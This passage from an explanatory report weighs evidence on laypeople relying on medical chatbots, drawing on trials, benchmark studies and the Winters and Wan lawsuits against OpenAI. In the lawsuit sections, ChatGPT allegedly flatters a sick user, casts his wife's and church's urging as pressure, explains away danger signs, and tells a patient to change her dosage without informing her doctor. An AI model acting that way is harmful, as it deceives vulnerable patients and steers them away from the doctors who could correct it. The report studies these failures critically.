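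The researchers also had the conversations, which show where the correct answers were lost. heise reports that the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations.

| Stage | Cases with a right condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

In 22 to 30 of every 100 cases, then, a model that could have named a right condition from the full scenario didn't name one from what the participant typed. In another, larger group, at least 30 of every 100, the model named a right condition but the participant didn't give it as an answer. At most about half of the participants who saw a right condition reported it, and the true share is lower if some people worked out the condition without the chatbot's help.

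### What users left out

Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) explain in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the Oxford team's own summary, that users often didn't know which details the model needed. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people tend to give information bit by bit. The public conversation records include similar cases, such as the person who only later mentioned what a clinician had said about a lab value. The omissions in the trial are more striking because participants had all the relevant facts in front of them.

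Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants given a scenario of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke caused by bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and got the correct advice to seek medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache" and got the suggestion that it might be a migraine, with advice to rest in a dark room, which could be fatal.

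Doctors learn to ask about sudden onset because it helps distinguish a bleed from a migraine. The second participant may not have known that it mattered, and the chatbot gave advice without finding out whether the onset was sudden. But this is a single pair of conversations, and a chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

### What users didn't take up

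The chatbots' replies often combined good and bad suggestions, and Bean and colleagues found that users struggled to tell the good from the bad. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the team also read 30 of the conversations closely and found some misleading or incorrect information from the models.

Under-reliance therefore only partly describes what happened. A participant who reads that her symptoms could be gallstones, indigestion or a stomach ulcer, and answers "indigestion", may have followed the wrong part of the chatbot's advice rather than rejected it. If one of three suggestions was right and people chose among them at random, they would report the right one a third of the time, however much they trusted the chatbot.

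This may also explain why the British trials' results seem to conflict. Three-quarters of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial followed the advice, while in the Oxford trial about half or more of the participants whose chatbot had named a correct condition didn't report it. People can follow any of several acceptable ideas for sleeping better, but a general willingness to follow advice doesn't help someone with a sudden headache pick out the one suggestion that matters.

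### How fair the comparison is

Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise that it was somewhat misleading to say the models did better "alone", since people with expertise had probably written the queries. Her objection is fair, because a model given a doctor's complete description has had the doctor's help.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first account and a well-organized case the *preformulation gap*, and notes that closing it is traditionally the doctor's job. Much of the skill is in asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors saw 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctors reached the diagnosis that was finally accepted after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history, before any examination or tests.

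Participants in the Oxford trial were also role-playing. A real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain moves when she lies down, and she has more reason to read the reply carefully. But she may also be frightened or feverish, and she has to describe her symptoms without a written account to work from. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants did.

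The trial gives less reason to blame users for choosing the wrong level of care. When given the full scenario, the models themselves chose the wrong level in 44% of cases, so many participants would have received bad advice on the decision that matters most for their safety even with perfect communication.

### Whether newer models would do better

The three models were state of the art in late 2024, according to Science News, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The models already scored 94.9% on identifying conditions, so better medical knowledge could add little. A newer model could help more by handling poor descriptions, asking for missing information, or making its main recommendation harder to overlook.

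Tests without human users give mixed evidence on this. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message to test whether models would detect the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received a truncated request about mild postpartum depression and wrote a detailed three-month plan without saying that important information might be missing. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash detected that a question had been cut off, but guessed the rest and answered anyway. Anthropic's Opus had no serious failure of this kind in 50 tries. GPT-5.5 was the only judge in these runs, but the examples suggest that current models differ considerably in how they handle missing information.

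Telling a model not to guess helps only partly. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and older ones such as GPT-4o. It instructed them not to assume anything about a patient that they couldn't observe, and instead to ask for clarification or describe what to look for. On average, 47.5% of their answers still contained at least one error. Even the best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%.

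Choosing the level of care remains difficult too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised being seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, which a real patient might well mention. The researchers designed the cases to stress the tool, so it would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

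No published trial seems to have used a 2026 model to repeat the Oxford comparison between chatbot users and a control group. A Chinese trial compares people who use DeepSeek with people who use a search engine, according to Veeva's copy of its registry entry, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. The trial also records each participant's guess before they get any help. That would allow the researchers to distinguish people whom the chatbot led away from a right answer from people who were wrong to begin with, but no results appear to be available yet.

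### Chatbots that ask questions first

If patients don't know what to mention, a chatbot could ask them, as a doctor would. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google with a "Wayfinding AI", a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks for missing details.

The researchers began with interviews in which people brought their own health questions. Eight of the first ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In the next round, the chatbot gave an immediate answer along with its questions, and only one of ten participants answered the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them among the long paragraphs, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. They then moved the answer into a separate column and left the questions in the main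 conversation.

For the main comparison, 130 American adults discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary model. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, its questions more relevant, and its answers better tailored to them, and they felt it understood their goals better, but they showed no clear preference about which model to use for a future question.

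This study is good evidence that a chatbot can draw out more information if its questions are easy to see. It doesn't show that the extra information led to better answers, because nobody checked the answers for accuracy. The researchers also told participants not to act on what they read, so the study couldn't measure later decisions. Because the layout and the chatbot's behaviour changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

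Questions from the chatbot may also help less with the larger loss in the Oxford trial, which came after the model had named a correct condition. A patient who has answered five sensible questions may pay more attention to the reply. She may also trust it more, whether it is right or wrong, because being asked good questions feels like being understood.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied a similar idea with people about to see a clinician. The team, also at Google, built a chatbot that asked about the visit, explained what to expect, answered health questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary. The control group used the same model with minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 American adults with an average age of about 50.

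| | Structured chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Clinician rated all steps comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinician rated all steps safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The structured chatbot did better on preparation, and the small difference in safety could easily be due to chance. But dropout weakened the randomized comparison. The researchers assigned 5,960 people to a chatbot, only 1,656 started using it, and the survey results come from 460 conversations. The remaining groups differed in some ways, such as the share of conversations about a specialist visit (35% with the structured chatbot and 23% in the control group). Tan and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and the main results on feeling prepared and knowing what to ask held up. The control chatbot was also instructed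 not to give diagnoses or medical advice, so it was probably more reserved than the chatbots patients normally use.

Patients' opinions of a conversation did not clearly match the clinicians' ratings of it, and Tan and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is no substitute for checking quality. This fits other evidence on patients' impressions, but the test was demanding because they looked for at least a moderate correlation (above 0.30) and the clinicians rated nearly all the conversations as safe, which left little variation for patients to detect.

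Two weeks later the researchers asked what had happened at the visit. Only 59 of the people who replied had seen a clinician, and 42 of them (71%) had raised the topics they had prepared. The share was almost the same for both chatbots, but the control group had only 13 people, so the study could have missed a large difference.

A trial in Pakistan should provide a more direct test. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences began recruiting in July 2026 and plan to enrol 220 people, according to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, another copy of a registry entry. One group will use a version of GPT-4o that asks about the patient's history and then lists possible conditions, how likely each one is, and what care to seek. The other will use ordinary GPT-4o. The modified version addresses both points at which users in Oxford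 missed the right answer, since it asks them for details and makes the reply easier to interpret.

The trial's own weaknesses include made-up scenarios, a model that is already old, and a finish date of July 2027. The trial also relies on written instructions to make the model ask questions. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which such instructions unexpectedly made models perform worse. Google's researchers gave the Wayfinding AI additional training as well as instructions.

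### Four weeks of daily use

All of these trials examined one conversation or a few. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest randomized evidence on longer use, though this MIT Media Lab and OpenAI study wasn't about health. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, the same length as the Chinese diary study.

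The trial randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and *emotional dependence*, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Emotional dependence is narrower than learned dependency, the habit of using AI to solve problems.

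People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. They were also lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. We therefore can't tell from the random assignment whether longer use made people dependent or whether people who were becoming dependent talked for longer.

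The study also had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show what four weeks of use does compared with none. Emotional dependence was first measured after a week of use, when it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study would have missed any change in the first few days.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence, but they are also hard to interpret. At the same amount of daily use, people who talked to a voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. But people spent more time with the voices, and comparing groups at equal use leaves out the part of the voices' effect that came from this extra time. Personal conversations were associated with slightly less dependence than open-ended ones, while impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users. This gives some reason to doubt that a patient has to confide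 in a chatbot to become attached to it. However, Fang and colleagues gave people set topics such as the history of technology, and a patient's practical questions about her own illness are neither clearly personal nor clearly impersonal.

In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers didn't test whether people became better or worse at recognizing a wrong answer.

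### The trial that is missing

No published trial seems to have assigned patients to use a general-purpose chatbot throughout a course of care and measured how often they followed its right and wrong advice. The hospital trial in Sichuan recorded what real patients did after their visits, but most of those who received the chatbot link didn't use it before their visits, and the researchers didn't compare patients' responses to right and wrong answers.

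Such a trial would need a manageable number of patients. Estimating an over-reliance rate of around 50% to within five percentage points would take about 385 wrong answers. If each patient received 40 answers in a month and 4 were wrong, researchers would need nearly 100 patients. They would need more in practice, because one patient's decisions tend to be similar, and more still for a comparison group without a chatbot. Reviewing the answers would be harder, because clinicians would have to judge about 4,000 of them and find out what each patient did next.

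Protecting participants from harm also limits what a trial can measure. Luettgau and colleagues removed harmful replies, but a trial that removes every wrong answer can't measure how patients respond to wrong answers. Clinicians could instead read the conversations each day and contact a patient only when an answer put that patient in danger. The trial would then not show what patients would have done with the most dangerous advice, but it could still measure how often they followed less dangerous mistakes.

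## Lawsuits and case reports of weeks of reliance

A few lawsuits and medical case reports describe people who, by their own or their families' account, followed a chatbot's dangerous advice for weeks. The lawsuits quote conversations at length, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations and no court has yet tested the claims about harm. Doctors' case reports are more reliable about the illness but may include none of the conversation.

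### Winters v. OpenAI

Quartz (2026) reported that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), in which his lawyers set out his allegations and include dated extracts from his chats.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt doctors largely dismissed his symptoms until they diagnosed a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis in 2024. He began using ChatGPT that June, mostly to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked about a numb thigh in October, he got advice to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a schedule of supplement doses for morning, midday and evening. His lawyers say reminders to see a professional became rarer as he used ChatGPT more.

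The crisis began in June 2025.

| Date | What happened to Winters | What ChatGPT allegedly advised |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Sudden dizziness at home | His vital signs were normal; it mentioned a neurologist in passing |
| 8 June | Severe dizziness while preaching; paramedics found him stable | Take it easy, and the symptoms would improve |
| 10 June | Too dizzy to walk, he crawled to the bathroom | How to get back to his recliner, then rest, fluids and breathing |
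| Late June | More dizziness and unstable blood pressure | Stay in the recliner; the condition would be serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes |
| 13 July, early | Tenderness in the groin | Very likely minor and not dangerous |
| 13 July, morning | Chest pain and breathlessness; he called 911 | |
| 14 July | Doctors had recommended a rehabilitation programme | Recover at home instead |

At the hospital, doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots blocking arteries in both lungs. ChatGPT had told Winters he had dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. One hospital doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had it.

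### Why the warnings didn't work

Winters had the first of several chances to change course on 8 June, when paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. That may have been a fair judgment at the time, but it also matched what ChatGPT told him later that day, and patients in the interview studies trusted a chatbot more when a professional seemed to agree with it.

People at his church then urged him to go to hospital. When he told ChatGPT that they thought he was crazy for not going, it replied that he was being "incredibly brave" and that most people, including well-meaning church members, didn't understand the path he had chosen. His wife is a registered nurse, but he told ChatGPT that he hadn't been able to explain to her what he was going through. It answered that this made perfect sense. The complaint doesn't record what she advised before the embolism.

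ChatGPT also made his worsening symptoms fit the diagnosis, calling each bad spell a "crash" and describing it as part of his nervous system's recovery. If improvement is taken as evidence that a treatment is working and decline as evidence that the body is adjusting to it, no symptom can prove the explanation wrong.

Winters also noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, first steering him away from medicines and later recommending some. Noticing a contradiction had made at least one of the Chinese diarists more doubtful. When Winters challenged ChatGPT, it acknowledged the change but said his body had needed to settle first. This sounds reasonable, and he had no easy way to tell whether it was a real medical reason or one the chatbot had made up to justify the change.

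According to his lawyers, Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he didn't need professional care. So he did have doubts, but he acted on them by questioning the same source again. When he said he was afraid, ChatGPT replied that fear isn't always the voice of God. The result resembles what Cao and colleagues call misplaced calm, though Winters seems to have been frightened for much of the time.

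He was still relying on ChatGPT the day after the embolism, when he told it that his wife would make him go to rehabilitation. It described her advice as pressure that might not be safe for him.

### How strong the case is

The complaint contains two explanations of the harm. In one, Winters developed clots because he sat still for weeks on ChatGPT's advice. In the other, which his doctors considered possible, small clots were already causing his dizziness at home, and ChatGPT would have delayed the diagnosis but not caused the first clots. In Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, which fits the second explanation. Both could be partly true if small clots made him dizzy and sitting still led to larger ones.

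The complaint leaves out some facts that would help to judge the case. ChatGPT discussed how to take hydroxyzine, nortriptyline and Lexapro, which all require a prescription in the United States. If he had prescriptions for them, a doctor may have known something of his condition that summer, but the complaint doesn't mention such a doctor. ChatGPT also gave him stretches to do, so it didn't only advise him to keep still. His lawyers write that "in many instances" it failed to direct him to urgent care, so it may sometimes have done so.

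The quoted messages deserve more weight than the lawyers' descriptions of them. Parts of the complaint seem to come from other lawsuits. It mentions a "fatal injury", although Winters survived, and delusions during a mental health crisis, which are not part of his story.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Winters' lawyers acknowledge that the product carried a label saying it could make mistakes and telling users to check important information. But a general label is weak protection against specific, repeated assurances that one's own symptoms are harmless. Disclaimers had no consistent effect in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment.

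### Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since her youth. Around 2021 her medicines became less effective, and she started having seizures almost daily. She took disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which is based largely on reporting by The New York Times. Wan began using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it that she saw it as a friend. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. She asked about relationships as well as medicine.

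Amazon laid Wan off in late 2025. Her parents allege that ChatGPT then helped her stop taking lamotrigine, her seizure medicine. According to the complaint, she went from 400 milligrams a day to none (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Her parents also allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Wan was found dead in her apartment on 14 February 2026. The family's law firm says the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026).

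Doctors use that term when a person with epilepsy dies unexpectedly and they find no other cause. The term doesn't establish why she died when she did. Stopping lamotrigine can bring on seizures, and uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor for such a death, so the parents' claim is medically plausible. But Wan was already at high risk, because she was having frequent seizures while still on medication. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies this way each year, and the rate is considerably higher among people whose seizures are poorly controlled. A court would have to decide how much the taper added to her risk.

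Wan's doctor was in the best position to stop it. Wan did write to a doctor, but she used ChatGPT to draft messages asking for lower doses of an antidepressant. She also asked ChatGPT whether "we" could cut the pills without telling the doctor. It answered that she absolutely could, and that "self-initiated dosage adjustment" was a common practice that some doctors tacitly accept. Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard of the term.

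In Harrison Dupré's account, this exchange appears to concern the antidepressant, not the seizure medicine. Cara (2026), in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, reports a similar allegation by the parents about the seizure medicine, that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter not to tell her primary care doctor about the taper. If she took that advice, her doctor had no chance to object. P18 in the Chinese diary study also changed her treatment on a chatbot's advice, but she told her doctor about the plan.

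Her slow speech and poor sleep could also have warned her, but ChatGPT allegedly told her to persevere. A summary attached to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) also states that ChatGPT reassured her about warning signs. As in Winters' case, a patient who expects to feel worse before she feels better may mistake a danger sign for progress.

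In October 2025, according to Winters' lawyers, OpenAI prohibited people from using ChatGPT for personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. The written rule apparently made little difference, since Wan seems to have stopped her seizure medicine afterward.

Her parents sued on 27 October 2026, and the next day EconoTimes noted that no court had tested their claim about the cause of death. A February order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) concerns the coordination of several similar cases, but it predates both Wan's and Winters' suits.

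### A poisoning without a transcript

The medical facts are firmer in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk. A 60-year-old man came to an American hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal level is below about 7.

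As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. For three months he had seasoned his food with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well at a check-up two weeks after he left.

He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, but thought the answer had probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and said that the context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, but he may have asked a different question or ignored a warning.

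The plan to give up chloride was also his own. He had studied nutrition at college, and ChatGPT may only have suggested a substitute. If so, his reliance differed from that of Winters and Wan, who returned to the chatbot repeatedly. He may have read one answer and followed it at every meal for three months.

He had symptoms that might have warned him, including tiredness, poor sleep, acne and unusual thirst. But none points clearly to salt, and he apparently mentioned them only once he was in hospital. He at first told the staff that he took no medicines or supplements, perhaps because he thought of the bromide as food. The laboratory results, which didn't depend on his account, corrected the mistake.

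### When a chatbot helped

Stories of benefit need the same scrutiny. *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain. ChatGPT found the diagnosis* (Holohan, 2023) describes an American mother who had spent three years looking for the cause of her son's pain. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line, along with details such as his refusal to sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it as the child grows. A neurosurgeon looked at the scans, confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

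A specialist's confirmation makes this case stronger evidence than a report that someone merely felt better. But most of the account comes from the mother's memory, and it isn't clear what else ChatGPT suggested or how many wrong ideas the family had already pursued. The boy's doctors also contributed by ordering the scan whose results the chatbot read.

The mother and Winters both turned to ChatGPT after years of unsatisfying appointments, gave it detailed medical information and got a diagnosis that seemed to explain everything. She took hers to a surgeon who could check it against the scans, while Winters began treating himself for his. These two cases suggest that using a chatbot's diagnosis to choose a specialist is much safer than relying on it instead of seeing a doctor.

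OpenAI's story of the woman whose mother suddenly lost her sight is weaker evidence, because the company selected it for a report promoting its product. ChatGPT's warning about a stroke was good advice, but many people would go to hospital for sudden blindness anyway. The case of P13's perforated eardrum is less dramatic but better documented, since she recorded the chatbot's advice in her diary within days and a doctor then examined her ear.

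### Why cases can't show how often this happens

These cases help establish the order of events. Winters' dated messages show what he asked after each new symptom, and they cover more than a year, far longer than any of the diary studies. Together with Wan's case, they also suggest that patients can keep relying on a chatbot despite contrary evidence when the chatbot explains to them what that evidence means.

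But someone who got the same advice as Winters, ignored it and went to hospital in June would have had little reason to sue. Nearly everyone who sues over bad advice followed it, so the over-reliance rate among them is close to 100%, however careful other users are. Reported successes are just as selective, because newspapers rarely cover a mother whose chatbot suggested a rare disease that her son didn't have.

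Counting lawsuits doesn't help much in estimating how common serious harm is, either. At least three accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence: Winters', Wan's and one over a fatal overdose, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. About 200 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, by OpenAI's count. If one in a million of them came to serious harm, 200 people would be harmed each week. The true number could be far lower or far higher and still lead to only three lawsuits, since most people who are harmed don't sue and some never connect the harm with the chatbot.

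Readers of these cases also know how they ended, which makes each warning sign look clearer than it was. Dizziness is common and usually has a harmless cause, and the paramedics who saw Winters in June didn't send him to hospital either. The complete conversations would allow a fairer judgment because they would show how often ChatGPT told Winters or Wan to see a doctor, and what each of them did on those days. The lawyers on both sides may obtain these conversations if the suits go ahead.
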